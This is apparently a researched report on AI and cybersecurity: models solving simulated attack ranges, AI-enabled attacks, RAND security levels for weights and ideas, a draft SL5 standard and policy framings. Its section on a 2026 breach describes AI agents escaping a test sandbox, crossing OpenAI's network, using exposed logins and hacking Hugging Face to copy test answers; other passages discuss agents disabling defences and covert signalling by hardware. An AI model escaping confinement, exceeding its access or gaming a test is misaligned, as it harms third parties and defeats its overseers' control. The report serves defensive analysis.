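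### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to do so.

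The Last Ones was weakly defended, so AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the attacker must take control of the research network. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

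| | The Last Ones (April 2026) | Zero Energy (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Weak | Much stronger |
| Route for the attacker | 32 steps | None planted |
| Models that finished | Claude Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra, in 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra, in 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Best-known failure | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time |
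| Defenders | None | Automated protection, but no people |

A small gain in reliability makes a big difference in a long attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished 30 per cent of its runs would be succeeding at each step 96.3 per cent of the time:

0.963³² = 0.30

Raising the figure to 98.4 per cent would double the completion rate to 60 per cent. TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*, a much weaker source than AISI, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six runs out of ten. Each version had only ten runs, so the difference could be luck. TokenFeed also says the later version solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls that the earlier one had failed to complete.

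The attacks on Zero Energy were cheap. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). One run took five hours and 18 minutes. AISI had spent five months developing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Anews, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours*, 2026).

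### What a network without defenders can't show

The Last Ones had no security team, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have stayed hidden. Zero Energy had software that blocks some attacks automatically, but no one to investigate or respond. In a real company, a person who noticed the intruder in the second hour of a 15-hour attack could disconnect the affected machines.

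AISI also made Zero Energy easier than a real target by switching off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own security features. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into, although they still had no passwords. AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test is therefore a much better measure of what a model can do once it is inside a network than of whether it can get in.

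The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. Its research network is a bit like the part of an AI company that holds algorithmic insights, but the models attacked Windows computers, and AI training clusters generally run Linux.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results weren't "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI thinks the models might have done better still with a bigger budget or a person guiding them.

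### AI in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large-scale one carried out almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, says people now need to intervene only at the critical decisions in such an attack. It also says that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Its reading of these cases should be treated with some caution, because it wants the United States to speed up its work on AI for cyber attack and defence, which would probably bring the company business.

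The NCSC has seen a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks where hackers connect an AI model to conventional hacking tools and let it plan, check the results and try again. Some of these attacks knocked services offline or gave the attackers a foothold, but they exploited known kinds of weakness, and the AI gave attackers no ability that ordinary hackers lacked. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

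This seems to conflict with Zero Energy, where the models devised new techniques. The most likely explanation is that most criminals don't have the best models with their safeguards switched off. If so, the NCSC describes what attackers can get now, while AISI describes what they may be able to get later.

In the best-known recent case, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The government hasn't named the tools or the attackers, and its investigation is unfinished, so AI's role is not yet confirmed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says AI-powered malware is highly likely to be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

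### What happens to the attacker scale?

RAND's classes of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the top operations of the strongest states (OC5), depend partly on how many skilled people, how much time and how much money an operation has. AI can replace some of the people and time. At $168 a run, the $10,000 budget of a professional opportunist (OC2) would buy 59 runs. Suppose that he aims each one at a different organisation and has only a 5 per cent chance against each. The chance that at least one attack works is:

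1 − (1 − 0.05)^59 = 0.95

The 5 per cent figure is hypothetical, but cheap attempts clearly help attackers who don't care whom they rob. They are less useful to someone who wants a particular company's model weights, because if the first attack fails, the next 58 will often fail for the same reason, and the company may notice them.

Access to a suitable model is probably a bigger obstacle than money. An attacker who asks a commercial model to break into a company will probably be refused and may lose his account. He could instead download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, which nobody can prevent. Booz Allen says that both American and Chinese models already have meaningful hacking abilities, and that models elsewhere are quickly catching up with the best ones. He could also use stolen weights, so the theft of one powerful model may give the thief a tool for stealing the next.

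AI helps attackers much less with the things a state can do besides hacking. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, points out that an AI agent can't plug in a device or follow somebody through a locked door without human help. More than half of the techniques for stealing insights on RAND's list depend on actions like these. A small gang with a good model might therefore hack like a much larger organisation but still be unable to plant an engineer in a laboratory or intercept a country's phone calls.

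AI may bring OC3 groups closer to what OC4 groups can do today without closing the gap between them, because states will have the same models and perhaps better ones. For an AI company, the main change would be a larger number of capable attackers. A defence that was adequate against a few hostile states may not be adequate against criminal gangs as well. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much.

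### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had made them less likely to refuse such work and put them in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that environment, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, the public repository for AI models and datasets. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and they copied some of those answers from its database.

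Hugging Face detected the intruders, stopped them and disclosed the attack publicly. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed the unusual activity. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable OpenAI model, which it had never planned to release, were responsible. It has since deactivated the unreleased model. The agents had also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other companies' services.

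METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. That is seven times the number of people in a typical OC4 operation, although an agent isn't equivalent to a trained spy. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that METR and Redwood Research wrote their analysis at OpenAI's request and looked only at 7 to 13 July.

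This limit matters because the public has mainly OpenAI's word for what happened in the months before the breach. OpenAI's report says that the behaviour behind the breach emerged more than two months earlier, and calls the breach a failure of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company also missed several warning signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

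Causing damage doesn't seem to have been the agents' goal. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But an intruder with the same access and worse intentions could have done serious harm. Thousands of organisations build on models and data from Hugging Face, which makes it part of their AI infrastructure. An altered model on Hugging Face could reach many of these organisations at once, as the tampered LiteLLM package did.

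### AI agents as insiders

To Hugging Face, the agents were outside hackers, but to OpenAI they were more like dishonest employees, because the company had put them on its own computers and given them work to do. RAND's researchers make the same comparison for hijacked robots.

An agent could turn against its host in at least three ways. A person with access could order it to. An outsider could manipulate it with a planted instruction or poisoned training data. Or the agent could have an objective its developers didn't intend, as apparently happened at OpenAI. Gekker and colleagues also cite research in which agents with harmless tasks exploited flaws or disabled defences when something blocked them. Irregular, a security company where three of the agenda's authors work, did that research, but the Hugging Face breach is independent evidence of the same behaviour.

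Companies usually protect themselves from insiders by giving a few trusted people a lot of access or many people very little. AI agents don't fit either approach, because a company may run thousands of them and give each one wide access. Gekker and colleagues say agents therefore combine "the hard parts of both" insiders and outsiders. Hundreds of agents can also work at once without tiring, and they can compromise each other.

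Asking a second person to approve dangerous actions works less well when the second person is an AI. Suppose that two human reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests, and that their mistakes are independent. Both will miss:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

Two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case the second catches nothing the first missed and 10 per cent still get through. Human reviewers may start approving everything if agents send them hundreds of requests a day.

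Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a distinct insider threat in their draft standard, but have no measures specifically against them yet.

### How urgent do experts think this is?

Gekker and colleagues asked experts which security projects the field should do first. One candidate was threat modelling of AI that attacks its own host, which means working out how such an attack might happen and what it would aim for. It ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

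The researchers began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects, which grew to 68. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated each project's importance from 1 to 5, though they could skip some. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts on it. They then calculated:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

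A neglected project scores better than an equally important one that many people are already working on. Threat modelling had the sixth-highest score, 0.65, but ranks higher in this list because the researchers left out a higher-scoring project on security audits, which was already among the ten most important.

The importance ranking is fragile because the researchers converted the ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points. Threat modelling's published average of 29.13 is possible only if eight experts rated it, with two giving it 5, three giving it 4 and three giving it 3:

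(2 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 3 × 1) / 8 = 29.125

If one of the experts who chose 4 had chosen 5, the average would have been about 40, and the project would have ranked sixth in importance. Its absence from the top ten is therefore very weak evidence of how important it is.

The experts did rank a closely related project, rules for what AI agents may do and who must approve their actions, third in importance. The agenda describes the field in early 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, so both projects might score higher now. Some of its authors could profit from the recommendations. Irregular sells security testing to AI companies, and another author co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for agents. The authors disclose these interests, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

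### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face's security team used AI agents to help detect and stop the intruders, then used its own open-source models to work out what the intruders had done. OpenAI's models later found more flaws in the software that had let the agents escape, and OpenAI reported them to the software's maker. Once customers install the fix for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw against them, with or without AI.

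AI could also make some very strong defences easier to build. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will never do certain things, such as send out more than a set amount of data. These proofs used to take so much skilled labour that few companies tried them. Gekker and colleagues think AI that writes code may make them practical for much more of the software that AI companies depend on, including the programs that confine their agents.

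Many organisations will be slow to benefit because they haven't dealt with older problems. The NCSC found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws in systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days. That may be too fast for some of a leading AI company's suppliers, such as the firm that maintains its cooling pumps, even if the company itself may manage it.

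The evidence that AI helps attackers is still stronger than the evidence that it helps defenders. AISI has measured AI attacks over dozens of runs, while the best evidence of AI defending a real network is one incident, described by two companies that want people to use AI for security. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Tests on these ranges should better show how much a competent defence reduces the models' success.

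## How much protection is possible, and at what cost?

A company can make a finished AI model very hard to steal, but only by working more slowly and keeping the model away from the internet. The ideas behind the model are harder to protect. RAND has defined five levels of protection for models, its researchers have since added five for ideas, and another group is writing a standard for the top level. There is much less public evidence of which levels the leading laboratories have reached.

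### Five levels for a finished model

RAND's security levels match its five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Logins that need more than a password, regular software updates, access only to what each employee needs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights on servers and never on laptops, security tests by outsiders, rewards for people who report flaws |
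| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Very few people with access to the weights, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, monitoring for disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, chips that shield the weights while using them, a ban on unauthorised devices |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed |

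A system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, while a system at SL5, the highest level, only "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being, partly because some of the equipment didn't exist yet. Its researchers didn't think off-the-shelf products could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

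SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks for a company at that level. Such a company might keep out an opportunistic hacker and still lose its secrets to an employee like Linwei Ding.

From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of security, so that an attacker who breaks one still faces the others. It wants two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, since a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. If an attacker had an even chance of breaking each layer, his chance of breaking them all would be:

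- SL3: 0.5² = 25 per cent
- SL4: 0.5⁴ = 6 per cent
- SL5: 0.5⁸ = 0.4 per cent

This arithmetic holds only if the layers differ from each other, because a single flaw could defeat all eight if they run on the same operating system. The layers also have to cover every copy of the model, because a thief will ignore the ones around the main copy if an engineer has left another copy on a poorly protected server.

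The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could do much to hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed proposals. Nobody outside a few intelligence agencies could test their measures properly, because the attack tools they have to withstand are secret.

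### Slowing the way out

If every connection out of the room that holds the weights passes through hardware with a fixed speed limit, a thief who has broken everything else still has to wait for the file. At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes:

8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At one megabit a second it takes:

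8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

The limit works even if nobody has noticed the thief. He will probably need longer than 93 days, because using the whole connection would block everybody else's work and attract attention. If he used a tenth of it, he would need two and a half years. He could shorten the theft by compressing the model first. Storing each weight with a quarter of the bits would cut the 93 days to 23, but reduce the model's quality somewhat. A company has to allow for compression when it sets the limit, and it still has to look for intruders while the limit slows them down.

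RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others said it would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses of the model in mind. A connection of one megabit a second carries about 125,000 characters of plain text each second, enough to send 200 characters a second to each of 625 simultaneous users. That is ample for a research team but far too little for a chatbot with millions of customers.

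The bandwidth limit does not protect an idea that fits in a sentence. A sentence of 200 characters is about 1,600 bits, which can be sent in less than two milliseconds at one megabit a second. To make the transfer take 93 days, the company would have to slow the connection to one bit every 83 minutes, and no other work could continue. Even then, a researcher could memorize the sentence and share it outside the company.

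### Five levels for ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore drew up a second scale, the insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each level is meant to counter the same attacker as the matching SL and adds to that SL's measures. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

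| Level | What it adds to protect ideas | How the company divides up knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders, and a block on macros (small programs inside documents) | No special rules |
| ISL2 | Encrypted messaging, and set procedures for employees who leave | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | No personal devices for AI research, limits on copying and screenshots, screening of new staff | Named compartments, each with a list of members, a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement |
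| ISL4 | Soundproof rooms, rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships | Encryption separates the compartments, so even a privileged user in one can't read the files in another |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearances, no remote work on protected ideas, living quarters on site | Nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments, and different compartments buy equipment through separate channels |

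The right-hand column describes compartmentalisation, which means splitting secret knowledge so that no one person has all of it. Compartmentalisation is the main difference between the two scales, because a company can't lock an idea in one place the way it can lock up model weights.

Compartments reduce the damage from a leak more than they prevent leaks. Imagine a laboratory with 300 researchers, each of whom has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking what he or she knows this year. If all 300 know a secret, the chance that it gets out is:

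1 − 0.995^300 = 0.78

If only 30 of them know it, the chance is:

1 − 0.995^30 = 0.14

But if the laboratory has ten secrets, each known to a different group of 30, there is still a 78 per cent chance that at least one gets out. The laboratory still gains a great deal, because one careless or dishonest person, or a spy placed there by a foreign state, can no longer give away all ten. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think such spies are hard to detect, and that compartments are the main defence against them at ISL4.

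Some of the other ISL4 measures come from espionage. A company might plant false details in documents to identify who leaked a copy, or require staff to take holidays so that irregularities come to light while they are away.

Compartments are hard to maintain in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas. Someone working to make training cheaper may need to know how the model works, what data it uses and how the chips communicate. The company's own AI tools can also undo the compartments. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code might reveal one team's secret to someone on another team who asks an innocent question.

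Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suspect that fully isolating ideas may be impossible. They are more optimistic about the lower levels. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good practice and put little burden on staff, and ISL3 is within the range of what security-conscious defence contractors already do. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the whole organisation works.

### The draft standard for SL5

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, published version 0.1 of a standard for SL5, the top security level. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

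They assume an OC5 attacker, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research. Its best model would be worth more doing internal research than serving customers, so the company could afford to take it off the internet. RAND's doubt that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a capable state would then not apply.

The standard describes one protected area inside another. The outer area is an air-gapped network for research. It can link several sites, including offices in San Francisco, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

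The inner areas, called weight enclaves, contain the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed can run there, so engineers can't log in and try out new code. Experiments designed by an AI model run outside the enclave, on confined machines. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too big for the limit travels on an encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure for the limit, since it depends on the size of the model and on how long the company needs to hold out.

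The buildings would follow many of the rules for the rooms in which American officials handle their most sensitive intelligence:

- walls, floor and ceiling that block sound and radio signals
- no windows unless safety rules require them, and no wireless devices
- entrances with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person

Racks that process the protected models need their own shielding to reduce the electromagnetic signals escaping from them by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. This is partly a precaution against the models themselves, because Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced AI might be able to send secret messages by varying the signals its hardware gives off.

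Employees would fall into five tiers according to how much harm they could do. All would fill in a disclosure form based on the one American officials complete for a security clearance, and those in the top two tiers would also be interviewed. Only the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

Three unresolved questions could change the design: whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material in outside data, and whether a long-distance connection can ever be safe from a state, even with two encryption devices.

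The last question matters a great deal to companies that want to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. One speculative idea in the draft is to carry the updates between sites once a day on a drive. A courier who delivers one terabyte a day moves as much data as a steady connection of:

8,000,000,000,000 / 86,400 = 93 million bits per second

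That is 93 times the one-megabit limit in the earlier example, but less than 1 per cent of a 10-gigabit connection. The updates would also arrive up to a day late. If nobody finds a better method, a company at SL5 might have to do all its training at one site. This would help keep the weights secret, but make the company more vulnerable to the kind of attack Iran carried out in the Gulf.

### Data centres that only run finished models

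A model is easier to protect during inference, when it has finished training and only needs to answer questions. In the conference talk *Security* (May 2025), Thiergart still listed whether inference could continue at all under SL5 as an open question. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility purpose-built for inference.

The design divides the system into partitions, so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically get access to the rest. It connects parts with data diodes, hardware that lets data through in only one direction. A diode that carries questions in can't carry weights out. The answers have to leave by another path, which the designer must control separately, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. Engineers use mathematical proofs to check that the rules for passing data between partitions work as intended. They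 keep each component small, with few features, because every extra feature has to be checked and could be attacked.

These precautions make the data centre awkward to use, because it has limited outside connections, its software is fixed, and few people can go in. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A commercial chatbot, which needs frequent updates and serves anyone with an internet connection, would be a poor fit.

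RAND says companies or governments could build these data centres today with proven technology, although two years earlier it had called SL5 impossible for the time being. The two statements can be reconciled because the 2024 assessment covered everything a company does with its weights, including research and sales to the public, while the new design covers one specialised job. But RAND's recommended next steps are detailed design and prototypes, so its confidence comes from the record of the individual components, and nobody has yet tested them together in a working facility of this kind.

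The design also can't protect a model before it reaches the inference data centre. If a spy copies the weights at the site where the company trained them, the spy's employer will have the model however secure that data centre is.

### What today's chips can't protect

Ordinary encryption protects model weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Somebody who controls the rest of the computer may be able to read the weights while they are decrypted. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by doing the calculation in a part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read.

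The owner of the weights also needs to know that the sealed part is genuine. In a step called attestation, the sealed part produces a signed statement of what it is and what software it is running. The owner sends the key to the weights only if the statement matches an approved version. According to Irregular, attestation lets the parties confirm that the software doesn't copy or leak what it processes. In principle, an AI company could then run its model in somebody else's data centre without trusting the people who work there.

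Anthropic describes this technique as part of its wider effort to protect its models, and says it can also keep customers' data private. A joint paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) treats these as separate problems, since the customer and the model's owner each have information to keep secret.

The experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed about many high-level measures, but agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step. It was not ready for everyday use at the time. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found several gaps:

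- Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on protection in the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection may get at the weights.
- Chipmakers don't promise to resist physical attacks, such as a technician who opens the machine and connects a probe.
- An attacker may be able to combine several approved operations, each harmless on its own, into a sequence that leaks data.

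Researchers have two ideas for the last problem. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or engineers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check those in advance. Merging wouldn't require changes from chipmakers, but it would complicate the software.

Protection also varies between chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal blog post by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the chip itself. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. If it keeps the same weights on all of them, a thief can target the least protected chip. A blog post is weak evidence of what Google's chips can do now, but any company that runs one model on several kinds of hardware would face the same risk.

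Companies can't fix most of these gaps by themselves. Chipmakers have to build security features into a design before manufacturing, years before the chips reach a data centre. A company that wants SL5 chips in 2028 needs to be negotiating with its suppliers already, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

### Speed, openness and recruitment

The biggest drawback of high security may be its effect on staff. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said in her talk that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that a very large share of its technical staff aren't US citizens. She thought companies couldn't replace these people and shouldn't want to. She also expected few leading engineers to agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

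Thiergart said that compartments as strict as those in government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", but the experts in the insights study strongly agreed that compartments are essential. The draft standard offers a partial compromise for weights by applying the strictest rules inside the enclaves and letting people experiment more freely on the surrounding network. It can't protect ideas as well, because they are spread across that network.

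Stricter security would also make companies less open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have the company review researchers' publications and social media posts at ISL4 and restrict their travel at ISL5. A scientist whose reputation depends on papers and conference talks might well prefer a competitor with looser rules. The task force also isn't sure how much of the monitoring privacy laws would allow in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

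The costs are easier to judge against what a theft would give away. Take a company that cares only about its lead over one rival, and whose security rules cost it one month of progress a year. If a major theft would hand the rival twelve months of progress, the rules are worth having when they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than:

1 / 12 = 8 percentage points

This leaves out all the other competitors, who would gain on the company during its lost month without stealing anything. It also leaves out harm to the public, which strengthens the case for security. A government worried about what a hostile state would do with the model might want strict security even if the company lost by it.

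The experts in the insights study mostly agreed that strong security is needed and would be expensive, though some argued for it and others complained about the expense. They disagreed about whether a particular company's ideas were valuable enough to justify the cost. An undecided company could reasonably start with the measures that take longest, such as secure buildings and screening systems, and postpone the rules that would disrupt daily work.

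### Can private companies do this alone?

RAND wrote in 2024 that implementing every SL5 measure would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart thinks SL5, unlike SL4 and below, will require government and industry to work together. But a few of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker.

Private companies are most likely to succeed at the engineering. They can buy shielding, build rooms without windows and limit a cable's data rate, and RAND's inference design relies on existing technology. But the government has some better equipment. Only the American government and its contractors can get the encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for the most sensitive traffic, and companies can use a programme of trusted chip factories only if they are working on a government contract.

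Vetting is much harder to do privately. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't see what intelligence agencies know about him. Thiergart and colleagues say their tiers are the closest private companies can get to government clearances, and that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to do better. Even government clearances can fail, as when Edward Snowden, who had one, copied secret files from the National Security Agency.

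Companies probably also need the government's help to find out whether their defences work, because a security team that has never seen a state's best tools can't be sure of stopping them. Thiergart has suggested that intelligence agencies could test the companies' systems by attacking them, and that the government could reward high security with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

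Government involvement has its own risk, because officials who help to design the defences will learn a lot about how to get past them.

### What level have the laboratories reached?

The public estimates are informal. The best-known one comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which stated that no company was meeting SL3. The paper began to circulate online in July 2025, but Belfield wrote it in September 2024. He makes the claim in half a sentence and gives no evidence for it, citing RAND only for the definition of the levels.

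Thiergart was slightly more positive in May 2025. She estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving firmly towards SL3, a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that the information wasn't public. Her work with the companies' security teams probably makes her better informed than most outsiders, but nobody can check her reasoning. The two estimates may not conflict, because a company still moving towards SL3 hasn't met it.

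In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. This is a guess. Their report is about how to protect ideas, and it does not rate individual companies.

The companies' statements are hard to match to RAND's levels. By 2024, several companies had published policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND found that these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. In its 2025 response to Gladstone AI's accusations, OpenAI referred to a rigorous security programme, which could describe anything from SL2 upwards.

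The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which is more recent than any of these estimates, reflects poorly on OpenAI's security. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but OpenAI's own agents got across its research network. This suggests that the ideas on that network are poorly protected. It is weaker evidence about the security of the weights, which OpenAI may guard more closely than its test environments.

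Under RAND's levels, a company at SL2 must let outsiders review its security, and a company at SL3 must hire an elite team to attack its systems, with access to the designs and code. The company has good reason to keep the findings private, since they would help a thief, but it could still let the assessor publish the level it reached. However, RAND didn't write its levels as a compliance regime, so a company that announces it has reached SL3 may have assessed itself. The draft SL5 standard similarly lets a company's own chief security officer approve its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that approval would mean much.

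## How do defence researchers put the case to policymakers?

Stopping attacks by the most capable states would cost AI companies more than most of them are likely to spend by choice, so researchers who think it necessary ask governments to fund the defences, coordinate them or require them. They present AI in five main ways: as a secret to guard from spies, as critical infrastructure, as a service the state can't do without, as a target in the rivalry between states, or as a source of dependence on hostile suppliers. These descriptions overlap, but they lead to different laws and sometimes opposite advice.

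### Five descriptions of the problem

People who treat AI as a secret to be protected worry about what a rival could do with a stolen model. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, China could use stolen models to write malware that is harder to detect and to speed up its own AI research. RAND's studies of model theft start from the same concern.

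People who call AI critical infrastructure focus more on the hospitals, banks and agencies that use it. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, prefers the phrase "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centres keep running through attacks and accidents. Strategists such as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival states may sabotage or bomb the largest clusters.

Some researchers worry about who makes the equipment. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, treats the power grid and data-centre hardware as a problem for counterintelligence, the work of stopping foreign spies. He points out that a large AI campus can change its power consumption almost instantly, which can threaten the grid over a wide area. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter, that the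 United States is no longer the only country that controls technology others need. He cites a speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics.

| Description | What it protects | From whom | Main evidence | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret | Model weights and methods | Spies, hackers and dishonest staff | Past industrial espionage, Ding's theft from Google, expert panels | Fewer copies, vetted staff, limits on outgoing data |
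| Critical infrastructure | The AI industry, including models, chips and data centres | Any attacker, and failures that spread | Surveys of how many people use AI, and one tampered coding tool | A lead agency, compulsory incident reports, minimum standards |
| A service the state needs | Data centres and their power and water | Saboteurs, hackers, storms and power shortages | Chinese hackers' access to American utilities, the Gulf strikes, grid forecasts | Spare data centres, more electricity, faster permits |
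| A target between states | The largest clusters | Rival governments and their armed forces | The strikes in the Gulf and Russia, and theories of deterrence | Distance, air defence, agreed limits on sabotage |
| Dependence on suppliers | Chips, cooling, power equipment and minerals | Governments with power over foreign manufacturers | Market shares, Chinese law and export controls, but few confirmed cases of tampering | Import bans, production at home, inspection of parts |

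The clearest conflict is over how many copies of a model to keep. Someone protecting a secret wants one closely guarded copy, while someone responsible for a service wants copies in several cities. Both may be right, but about different models. An unreleased model used for laboratory research can stop for a week without hurting the public, but a model that helps run an ambulance service can't. Security can also conflict with speed, because a country that refuses Chinese cooling equipment and transformers will probably build its spare data centres later and at greater cost.

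### Does AI pass the official tests?

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI isn't one of them. The fullest argument for adding it is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, which the non-profit group published in August 2026. Its authors, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, use four tests that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed after Congress asked it to review the list of sectors:

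- The sector is a collection of assets, systems or networks with common functions.
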